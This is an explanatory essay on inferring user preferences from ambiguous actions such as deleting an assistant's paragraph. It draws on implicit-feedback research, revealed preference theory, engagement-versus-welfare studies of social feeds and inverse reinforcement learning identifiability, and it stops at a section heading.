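# Inferring preferences from user actions that have several possible motives

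## Actions, motives and preferences

Inferring preferences from user actions means working out what people want from software by looking at what they do with it. Streaming services do this when they choose the next song, and search engines do it when they rank pages. Makers of AI assistants now do it too when they train new models partly on records of how people used the old ones. This is difficult because people do the same thing for different reasons, and the software records only what they did.

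Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to add a paragraph to a report, then deletes it a minute later. The paragraph may have been bad, or it may have been sound but too chatty for a report to the board. The user may have copied it into an email and no longer needed it in the document. Or the report may have been over its page limit, and the user had to cut something. The software records the same event in all four cases, but the assistant should write better content in the first, use a different tone in the second, and change nothing in the other two.

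Three kinds of technology come up repeatedly in this field. A recommender system picks items, such as films or news stories, that a user will probably want. A language-model assistant is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write responses to people's requests. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, giving it a numerical reward for its results so that it shifts toward whatever earns more. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. If the reward used in training depends on what users do, misreading a deletion as dislike teaches the system to avoid paragraphs that users were happy with.

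### What the terms mean

An action is something a user does that the system can record, such as deleting, skipping, closing or asking for a new answer. A motive is the user's reason for the action, which the system does not observe. This is close to what philosophers call a motivating reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines as, roughly, the reason for which someone acts. The entry separates this from a normative reason, which favours the action whether or not anyone acts on it. In its example, a finance minister brings in a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but a corrupt minister's motivating reason might be to help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company.

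A good reason to delete the paragraph may likewise not have been the user's motive. Suppose the paragraph contained a factual error. A system that checked the text afterwards would find the error and might conclude that it was the motive. But the user may never have noticed the error and may have been thinking only about the page limit.

A preference is what the user would rather have, as distinct from what they did on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". Deleting a paragraph shows that the user preferred the document without it at that moment, but not whether they would have liked a shorter or more formal version. Preferences also depend on purpose. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they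 want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

Explicit feedback is a rating, button press or statement that a user gives to tell the system something. Implicit feedback is evidence about preferences from actions the user took for other reasons. Giving a paragraph a thumbs-down is explicit feedback, while deleting it is implicit. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky described building a television recommender using only implicit feedback. They wrote of the viewers, "We can only guess their preferences and true motives." A purchase may be a gift, and a television may be playing to someone who has fallen asleep. Inaction is also ambiguous, since a person who never watched a show may dislike it or never have heard of it.

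### Sorting the actions

Researchers were cataloguing these behaviours long before chatbots. In 1998 Oard and Kim, in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, sorted them into examination, retention and reference, and put deleting under retention. Three years later Oard and Kim, in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, added annotation and a second axis, the smallest unit that a behaviour normally applies to: a segment of a document, a whole object, or a class of objects. In 2003 Kelly and Teevan, in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, added a row for creating things, along with some further behaviours such as scrolling and querying. Their extended version looks like this:

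| Purpose of the behaviour | Segment | Whole object | Class of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Scroll, listen, view, run a query, find a term | Select | Browse |
| Retain | Print | Delete, save, buy, bookmark, send by email | Subscribe |
| Refer to | Quote, copy and paste | Cite, link to, reply to, forward | |
| Annotate | Mark up | Publish, rate | Organize |
| Create | Edit, type | Author | |

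Oard and Kim count "delete" among the ways of retaining something because retention is where a system can directly observe negative evaluations. They claim only that where software keeps things by default, as some email systems do, a decision to delete "might support an inference" that the user values the deleted object less than the objects they kept.

An assistant's draft meets that condition, because the paragraph stays in the document until someone removes it. But people delete text constantly while they write, so deleting a paragraph from one's own report looks at least as much like "edit", in the bottom row, as like clearing out an inbox. Kelly and Teevan noted that actions could be put in the wrong row. For example, saving a newly written document looks like retaining but is really part of creating. They also found the units ambiguous, since a web page is both an object and a segment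 of the site that contains it. Similarly, someone evaluating the assistant's response may treat the deleted paragraph as a whole object and see the deletion as a judgment of it, while someone thinking about the report may treat the paragraph as a segment and see the deletion as a revision.

The table helps a designer notice which actions might be worth recording, but it doesn't show how much each one should count.

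### How much a deletion should count

Bayes' rule is the standard method for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses the belief's starting probability and how often the evidence appears when the belief is true and when it is false. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the chance that the user dislikes the paragraph, before they do anything, is 0.30. (Bad content and wrong style both count as dislike here.) Users delete a paragraph with probability 0.80 if they dislike it. If they don't dislike it they still delete it with probability 0.25, because they have copied it elsewhere, or the document is too long, or for some other reason of that kind. Then:

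P(disliked, given deleted) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.25) = 0.24 / 0.415 ≈ 0.58

Suppose users dislike 300 of 1,000 paragraphs and delete 240 of those. They have no objection to the other 700 but delete 175 of them anyway. Of the 415 deleted paragraphs, 240, or 58 percent, are ones they dislike. A deletion therefore raises the chance of dislike from 30 to 58 percent, and a system that treated every deletion as a rejection would be wrong about 42 percent of the time.

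Multiplying the starting odds of dislike, 3 to 7, by the ratio of the two deletion rates, 0.80 to 0.25, gives the new odds. Statisticians call this ratio, here 3.2, the likelihood ratio. If users deleted only 5 percent of the paragraphs they were happy with, instead of 25 percent, a deletion would raise the chance of dislike to 0.87. If they wiped the document at the end of every session, and so deleted 80 percent of paragraphs whether they liked them or not, the ratio would be 1 and a deletion would carry no information about dislike. Users delete the paragraphs they dislike at the same rate in all three cases, so the weight of a deletion varies only with how often other motives produce it.

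Suppose next that the system also records whether the user copied the text before deleting it. Copying and then deleting has probability 0.04 if the user dislikes the paragraph and 0.15 if not. That leaves 0.76 and 0.10 for deleting without copying. For the same 1,000 paragraphs:

| What the user did | Disliked | Not disliked | Chance of dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, all cases | 240 | 175 | 0.58 |
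| Copied, then deleted | 12 | 105 | 0.10 |
| Deleted without copying | 228 | 70 | 0.77 |
| Left in place | 60 | 525 | 0.10 |

Deletion alone is a weak signal, but it becomes more informative once we know whether the user copied the paragraph first. Deletion without copying is fairly good evidence that the user disliked the paragraph, while deletion after copying is evidence against dislike and, with these figures, exactly as favourable a sign as leaving the paragraph alone. Even the 0.77 figure doesn't show whether the content or the style was at fault, so it doesn't help us decide what to fix.

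Oard and Kim describe experiments from 2000 in which Kim and colleagues tracked how long people read journal articles and whether they printed them. Every article that people printed was relevant, although they had read many of these only briefly on screen, which would normally suggest that an article isn't relevant. Presumably they meant to read them on paper.

Copying does not indicate interest in every setting. Kelly and Teevan summarise a 1994 study in which Morita and Shinoda had eight people read newsgroup articles for six weeks and rate their interest in each. People spent longer on the articles that interested them, but whether they saved or copied an article had no relation to their interest in it. The sample was small, but the result suggests that designers need to measure a rate like the 0.15 above in the product where they mean to use it.

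Hu and colleagues argue that the number of times someone does something indicates how confident a system should be that the person likes the item, not how much they like it. A viewer may watch a favourite film once and a merely decent series every week. They reason that a recurring action is more likely to reflect an opinion than a single one, which can have many causes.

Bayes' rule supports this when each action is separate evidence. With the same invented figures, suppose the question is whether the user dislikes the assistant's style in general. Each deletion multiplies the odds of dislike by 3.2, so two deletions raise its probability to 0.81. This calculation assumes that, given the user's opinion of the style, one deletion doesn't make another more likely. But someone trimming a report to its page limit may delete five paragraphs in ten minutes for that reason alone, and a system that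 counted five separate pieces of evidence would assign a high probability to a false conclusion.

### Why assistants have to learn from behaviour

The ambiguity of user actions matters because users seldom say what they think. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. In roughly 36,000 turns, the developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, or 0.6 percent. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1 to 3 percent for the share of users who ever give such ratings. Rating a response interrupts users' work and brings them little benefit. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that prompting users for ratings can also be disruptive.

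Behaviour is more plentiful than explicit feedback. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 40,000 sessions from a widely used Chinese assistant and found that users pressed the dislike button 65 times, repeated a query 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. They used rules to find the repeats and rephrasings and a language model to check them, and they class both as signs of dissatisfaction. That is a reasonable reading of most repeats, though a user who asks for a joke twice may have enjoyed the first one and want another. They also note that a user who shares a response may be pleased with it or may want to complain about it. Inaction is ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with a response and never copy it.

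Search engines got around the shortage of ratings by learning from clicks, but assistants offer little to click on. Chang and colleagues instead recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the eye movements of 59 paid participants as they read responses from language models. A model that predicted which of two responses a participant preferred was right about 55 percent of the time from the text alone and 64 percent with the recordings added, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The movements clearly carry some information about preference, though not a great deal. Mouse movements can also have another motive, because people reading a long response have to move the mouse to it in order to scroll.

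Companies already train models on this sort of evidence. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained models on data from individual subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant, unless the subscriber opts out. The data include thumbs ratings and the outputs that users "accepted or modified". A programmer may modify a suggestion because it was wrong, or because it was good and needed only the right variable names.

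In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. According to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), Meta combines these descriptions with the signals it already had, including behaviour. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, objects that "a trace is not an explanation". Someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably show which.

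## Deciding what to infer: choices, tastes or welfare

Whether it matters why someone finished a video depends on what the system will do next. A streaming service deciding how much of the next episode to download in advance only needs to predict whether the viewer will keep watching, because the episode uses the same bandwidth if they are frightened or delighted. A service choosing what to recommend tomorrow also needs to infer why they watched.

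A designer can try to infer what the user will do, what the user likes, or what is good for the user. Suppose someone learning French pastes every exercise into an assistant and asks for a translation. A system that predicts actions would prepare tomorrow's translation in advance. A system that has learned the user's tastes would also keep the translation short and leave out the notes on grammar. But the user might learn more French by attempting the exercise first, and their past requests would not show this.

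Choices, tastes and welfare are easy to confuse as targets of inference, partly because an influential tradition in economics ties preference very closely to choice.

### Preference as a pattern in choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to remove "utility", the satisfaction that people supposedly get from goods, from the theory of consumer demand, because many economists thought it impossible to measure. He wanted to start from what people buy and assume only that their purchases are consistent. A shopper who buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B must not buy B on another occasion when they could have afforded A. Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

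Suppose apples and pears cost £1 each, and a shopper with £6 buys four apples and two pears, though two apples and four pears would have cost the same. A week later pears cost £2 and the shopper has £10. If they spend it all on two apples and four pears, they break revealed preference theory's consistency rule, because four apples and two pears would have cost only £8. The rule applies whatever the shopper thinks of either fruit. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older theories began with preferences and derived choices from them, whereas revealed preference theory begins with choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal way of representing them.

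*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces how Samuelson's attempt to abolish utility led to a method for calculating it. In 1950 Houthakker strengthened the consistency condition so that it had all the same implications for demand as utility theory. In 1967 Afriat showed how to use a finite list of purchases to construct a utility function, which gives each bundle a score. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict unobserved ones. A recommender system does much the same when it learns a score from past clicks and applies it to new films.

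This method requires few assumptions about the mind. Beck distinguishes it from the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should consider, and from the stronger claim that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Software designers seldom defend either claim, but a team that records only clicks and deletions works as if the first were true.

### Manners, commitments and mistaken beliefs

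Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, began criticising this doctrine in 1973. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) contains the best-known example. A dinner guest sees one apple left in a fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, the guest would have taken one. The guest picks nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, which breaks the consistency condition. But a person can like apples and not want to take the last one without being confused. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

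One answer is to describe the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, and once we list them separately the contradiction disappears. This works only if the observer already suspects that manners matter. Otherwise the observer has no more reason to record the number of apples than the colour of the basket. A user who deletes a joke from a shared document but keeps it in their private notes will look inconsistent to a system that doesn't record who can read each document.

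People can also choose against their own interests without making a mistake. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe the central distinction in Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy if they help a stranger because the stranger's distress upsets them, and they feel better when the distress ends. They act from commitment if they help because they think it is right, even if it leaves them worse off. For example, a student might discard an assistant's essay that they think is excellent and write another by hand because the school forbids AI writing.

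The philosopher Daniel Hausman and other critics argue that choices show preferences only if we also know what the person believed. Beck illustrates this with a case from Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's later choices badly. Users can have mistaken beliefs about software too. Someone may ask for a new answer believing that the old one will stay available, and a system that assumes they meant to discard it will overestimate how much they disliked it.

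In 2012, Hausman argued that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning that they rank options by everything the person considers relevant. On this account, the student prefers, all things considered, to write the essay by hand, but likes the assistant's prose better. A system learning to write for this student should infer which prose the student likes. Knowing the school's rule would also help, because it explains why the student didn't use the assistant's essay.

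### The case for staying with behaviour

The revealed preference approach still has able defenders, and the most uncompromising in economics are Gul and Pesendorfer. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) argues that economics and psychology address different questions and use different evidence, so a finding about brains or feelings cannot refute a model that is only about choices. A post on the economics site Econlib (2006) accepts that evidence about one subject can't refute a claim about an unrelated one, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics independent of psychology by definition.

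Gul and Pesendorfer also accept that, on their view, data on choices cannot separate what someone chose from what they ought to have chosen. An economist who calls an outcome better for a person means only that the person would choose it. This is a coherent definition of "welfare", but a company that adopts it can't cite heavy use of its product as evidence that the product improves people's lives, since that claim would then mean only that people choose to use the product.

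In a defence published in 2021, Thoma concedes more to the critics, agreeing that economists must describe options as the person understands them. This accounts for the wasabi case. But Thoma maintains that preferences can still be summaries of choice. For example, someone might drink coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next because they have an important meeting and want to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting. Thoma doubts that people have such detailed rankings in their heads. They like coffee and sometimes want to stay calm, and the economist constructs the ranking from what they do.

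In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends describing the options in whatever detail best captures the choices in the setting of interest, and only then asking what mental states explain the pattern. This is sensible advice for anyone building a recommender, since a learned score may not correspond to any feeling in the user. Welfare is a separate question, because a summary of what people choose does not by itself show whether the choices are good for them.

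Beck replies that deciding which features belong in the description of an option requires psychology. A feature belongs if it would change the choice, and the obvious reason it would do so is that the person cares about it. So the economist still has to find out about motives. Beck then supposes that we watch the coffee drinker only on days without important meetings. A score that always puts coffee above tea fits every observation, but it will fail on the first day with a meeting. This seems to me the decisive point for software, since companies constantly apply what they learned in one setting to another.

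### How longer use can go with lower value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers choices that people regret even as they make them, unlike the intended choices discussed so far. Its example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. But a guest who finished a bowl of salad might well want more.

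Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. A session then works like this:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, knowing roughly how such visits turn out.
2. Each item the user still wants is worth v on average. The time it takes has a value W, which is what the user could have got from doing something else.
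3. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items are worth nothing to it.
4. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically, whether or not system 2 has had enough.

The authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. The session has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains the user v − W per item. An unwanted part may follow, which lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and loses the user W per item. Adding the two parts gives:

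Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, system 2 never opens the app and both figures are zero. The numbers in this table are invented, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Average session length | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
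| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.83 | about 10 items | about 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the average session from five items to eight. One makes the user better off and the other worse off, but a company that looked only at average session length would count them as equally successful. If it kept increasing the content's moreishness, sessions would go on lengthening until the user suddenly quit the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing that varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value. The company in their model wants to maximise the user's welfare, but goes wrong because it uses time spent as the measure.

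Content that grabs people is often also content they enjoy, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that in the same example v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The value to the user then increases until p is about 0.55, when sessions are about 6 items long. Beyond that, the value falls while sessions keep lengthening to about 14.5 items. Time spent is therefore a good guide to value only up to that point, and session length alone doesn't show where that point is.

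The model's weak point is its assumption that system 2 is right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the common practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences underneath. They doubt that each person contains a rational agent whose preferences an economist could recover. Someone who plans to watch documentaries and watches comedies may have weak self-control, or may have overestimated how serious their tastes are. The equations show that use and value can differ, but they don't determine which of this person's two wishes should count.

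In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and is meant to keep the kitchen suitably stocked. They assume the pantry is sold like any other appliance, which removes the suspicion that its maker profits from overeating. A pantry that predicted consumption perfectly could still keep buying biscuits for an owner who was trying to give them up.

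"Inversion" means inferring the mental state that produced a behaviour. Designers often skip this step, and as *The Inversion Problem* puts it, their algorithms "predict one thing while hoping for another". A recommender predicts clicks, though its designers hope to find preferences. Software that imitates a radiologist predicts the diagnoses a possibly tired doctor makes on the spot, though its designers hope to match the doctor's considered judgment. Better prediction doesn't solve either problem, since a perfect copy of the radiologist would include the errors.

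### Measuring the gap on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how far a real system's choices departed from what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether each user would reply, repost, linger and so on. The researchers recruited 806 users. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets that this algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

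The researchers compared two timelines for the same people and randomised only the order of the tweets. They reported differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. A positive difference means the algorithm's selection scored higher than the most recent tweets.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
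| Tweet is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants liked its selection only very slightly better than the chronological list overall, and they preferred the chronological list for political tweets. The algorithm's advantage was therefore clearer in time spent than in what people said they wanted.

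The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It was less angry and partisan than the algorithm's timeline, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side. Giving people what they say they want could therefore leave them hearing less from people they disagree with, which is one reason not to treat stated preferences as a measure of welfare either. However, the third timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform would have far more civil posts from opponents to choose from.

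The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered at a single point in time. People may also tell a survey what they think they ought to want. The audit therefore measures a gap between two imperfect signals. Still, the political result would be hard to explain if engagement and stated preferences measured the same thing.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at separate actions in a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They compared the two with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Users' values correlated moderately (0.30) with those in posts from accounts they followed, and slightly negatively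 (−0.15) with those the algorithm promoted.

Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values at between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the party. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, plausibly because people often reply to posts to argue with them. That would matter a great deal to the ranking, because X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. But Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with labelled values, few of them replies, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

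### Whether preferences should be the target at all

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether an AI system should try to satisfy preferences at all. They object to treating preferences as the foundation for describing people, learning about them and deciding what a system ought to do. They argue that preferences are a poor summary of human values, which can conflict in ways that no single ranking captures. Instead, they would hold a system to standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects have agreed on.

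The example of the French learner shows why this is appealing. A good tutor doesn't give the translation every time a pupil asks, and knowing what tutors are for is enough to see why, without a theory of the pupil's deepest preferences.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with a system. If an assistant always writes in the same cheerful tone, its users may come to expect that tone and then to want it. An assistant that changed its users' preferences to match what it already does would look as good as one that served them, if satisfied preferences were the only measure.

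A defender of preferences can answer that roles leave most of the detail open. An assistant's role includes writing reports, for example, but the assistant has to learn about the user to find out whether they want a formal or a friendly tone. The people affected also can't agree on a standard without expressing preferences about it. And if preferences are total evaluations in Hausman's sense, they already include a person's moral commitments, which weakens the complaint that they leave out values. These replies justify keeping preferences as evidence, but they give less support for making their satisfaction the final goal, particularly where the system has helped to create them.

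### What each target requires of the data

Predicting choices is the least demanding target, and the easiest to check, because the designer can wait and see what the user does. It requires records of the user's actions, the options available, and any circumstances that change the choice. These records also have to cover the situations in which the system will use them. A month of requests from the French learner would predict another month of requests quite well, but perhaps not the requests made in the week before an exam.

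To learn tastes, the system also needs evidence of what the user believed and was trying to do, and evidence of what they like that doesn't come from the same ambiguous actions. Recording more of those actions won't be enough, because many different sets of wants can produce identical behaviour. Survey answers and "show less" buttons can help. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. Users rarely answer such questions, so engagement still dominates ranking.

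Before choosing what to measure, a designer who wants to infer welfare must decide what counts as good for the user and who gets to say. Data cannot settle either question. If the standard is the user's own considered view, return visits may be more informative than long sessions, because in the two-systems model system 2 decides whether to open the app. In the preprint of their audit, Milli and colleagues (2023) mention a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of return visits in this way. However, people also return to software because their employer requires it, so return visits can have several motives too.

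For the French learner, a better measure might be how well they translate a new passage without help a month later. But that measure only makes sense if they are trying to learn French. Someone who only needs to get through a compulsory course, or to read the menus on a week's holiday, might reasonably prefer to be given the translation.

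## Why behaviour alone cannot fix the motive

The French learner may want to learn the language but keep giving in to a shortcut, or may only want to pass the course. The learner's requests fit both explanations equally well. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have proved a good deal about when we can infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Watching people in enough different situations removes some of the obstacles, but others remain however long we watch.

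### From behaviour back to reward

IRL uses terms from reinforcement learning. A state is everything that matters about a situation at one moment, such as a report with the assistant's paragraph in it. An action, such as deleting the paragraph, leads to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the person. A policy specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The optimal policy produces the most total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

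Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding the reward function behind a policy or a record of actions. According to the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave methods for solving it and identified what they called "degeneracy": many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

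In the extreme case, a reward function that assigns zero to everything fits any record of behaviour perfectly. To a user who cares about nothing, keeping a paragraph is as good as deleting it, so every policy earns the highest possible total, which is zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains how Ng and Russell got around this. Among the reward functions that fit, they chose one that made the person's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and they favoured functions with few non-zero rewards. Their method produces an answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the true one.

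A less trivial ambiguity is which step of a sequence the person wanted. Suppose a company's report template doesn't allow empty sections, and a user deletes the assistant's paragraph and writes their own. Perhaps the user wanted their own words in the report. With invented numbers, their version might be worth 2 to them, the assistant's 1, and deleting nothing in itself. Or perhaps they wanted to be rid of the assistant's text, so deleting it is worth 2, leaving it is worth 1, and writing a replacement is worth nothing. Either way, the user gets 2 by deleting and rewriting and 1 by leaving the paragraph alone, so even a thousand such deletions won't show which motive the user had.

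Suppose the company changes the software so that it immediately fills every gap with another draft. A user who wanted their own words no longer gains anything by deleting, but one who was glad to be rid of the assistant's text will delete the new draft too. IRL researchers call shifting reward from one step to another in this way "potential shaping". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem that behaviour in a single environment determines rewards only up to such shifts, however rich the data.

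This limitation is serious because the main reason to infer a reward function is to predict behaviour when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and seldom varied the tax by much. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and used them to predict the effects of tax rates Denmark had never tried. Economists who do this often assume they already know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, and they calculate the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust point out that if this assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about new policies may be false.

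### What better-chosen situations can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an ambiguity "representational" if no experiment can remove it. The reward of zero everywhere is one example. Another is the choice of units, since someone who values four outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves the same as someone who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call an ambiguity "experimental" if two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would produce different behaviour in others, so that further experiments can remove it.

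In one illustration, a person in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. The path sometimes passes through another square, y, and the observer can't tell whether the person also likes y or only crosses it to reach x. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the person's route shows that they value y. In another, they choose y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, so the observer can estimate how much more they like x than y.

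If the experimenter can arrange any consequences they like, a simple procedure recovers the whole reward function, apart from its units:

1. Offer the person choices between pairs of outcomes, keep the winners, and repeat until one outcome is left. This is the best one. Find the worst in the same way.
2. For every other outcome, offer a choice between getting it for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst.
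3. Adjust the odds of each gamble until the person has no preference. Those odds show where the outcome lies between worst and best.

Each experiment can test many outcomes at once, so measuring a hundred outcomes to a precision of one percent would take only about 20 experiments. Software companies don't have this much control over their users' lives, but they can vary what a button does. For instance, they could turn the automatic filling of gaps on for some reports and off for others. Even limited variation helps. In simulations where Amin and Singh could only move the walls of a maze, the best result from any single maze still had an error of more than 5 on a scale of 10.

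Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) later studied a less intrusive setup, in which a system does a series of tasks for someone who gives a demonstration only when the system surprises them. Users provide something similar when they correct an assistant's work.

Even in theory, observing people in different environments can't always reveal what they want. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which observing two people who want the same things but act in different environments is enough. It also proves that no number of people is enough if some part of the environment changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does. A user may be happier on Fridays, but this never affects their choices because they can't make Friday come sooner. Not knowing this does little harm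 to an assistant that only has to choose between actions, since its actions can't change when Friday comes either.

### Three users who delete equally often

Amin and Singh's procedure relies on people always choosing what is best for them. Since real people don't, most researchers assume noisy-rational choice, under which people choose better options more often but not always. The usual formula, which IRL researchers call Boltzmann rationality, makes the chance of an option proportional to exp(β × reward):

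P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this as the most common model of human feedback, and credits it with capturing the fact that people make more mistakes when two options are nearly as good as each other. With only two options, deleting and keeping, the formula becomes:

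P(delete) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The gap is the reward for deleting minus the reward for keeping. Suppose a user deletes a certain kind of paragraph 90 percent of the time. The odds of deletion are 9 to 1, so β times the gap must equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2. This fixes the product of β and the gap, but not the value of either. The table shows three users who fit the record equally well. Each user's gap is the number of minutes of their own time they would give up to have the paragraph gone. The last column covers a case where the same kind of paragraph appears in a locked report and would take a minute to remove.

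| User | β | Gap (minutes) | How often they delete | Removing it from the locked report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a mild dislike | 4 | 0.55 | 90% | Not worth a minute |
| Careless, with a strong dislike | 0.5 | 4.4 | 90% | Worth a minute |
| Reliably picks what they like less | −1 | −2.2 | 90% | A mistake even if it took no time |

A user may pick the option they like less by mistake. For example, they may confuse the icons for deleting and archiving, which is the kind of false belief Hausman had in mind.

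An experiment can distinguish the careful user from the careless one. Suppose deleting takes half a minute longer than before. The careful user's gap shrinks from 0.55 to 0.05, and the formula predicts they will delete only 55 percent of the time. The careless user's gap shrinks from 4.4 to 3.9, and the formula predicts they will still delete 88 percent of the time.

But this test works only because we assumed that people dislike wasting half a minute. Someone with the careful user's preferences reversed, who likes the paragraph and enjoys the delay, would make the same choices if their β were −4. They would also delete the paragraph 90 percent of the time, and 55 percent with the delay. Flipping the signs of both β and every reward doesn't change a person's choices, so no delay or price could tell these two people apart.

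### Any reward fits some way of choosing

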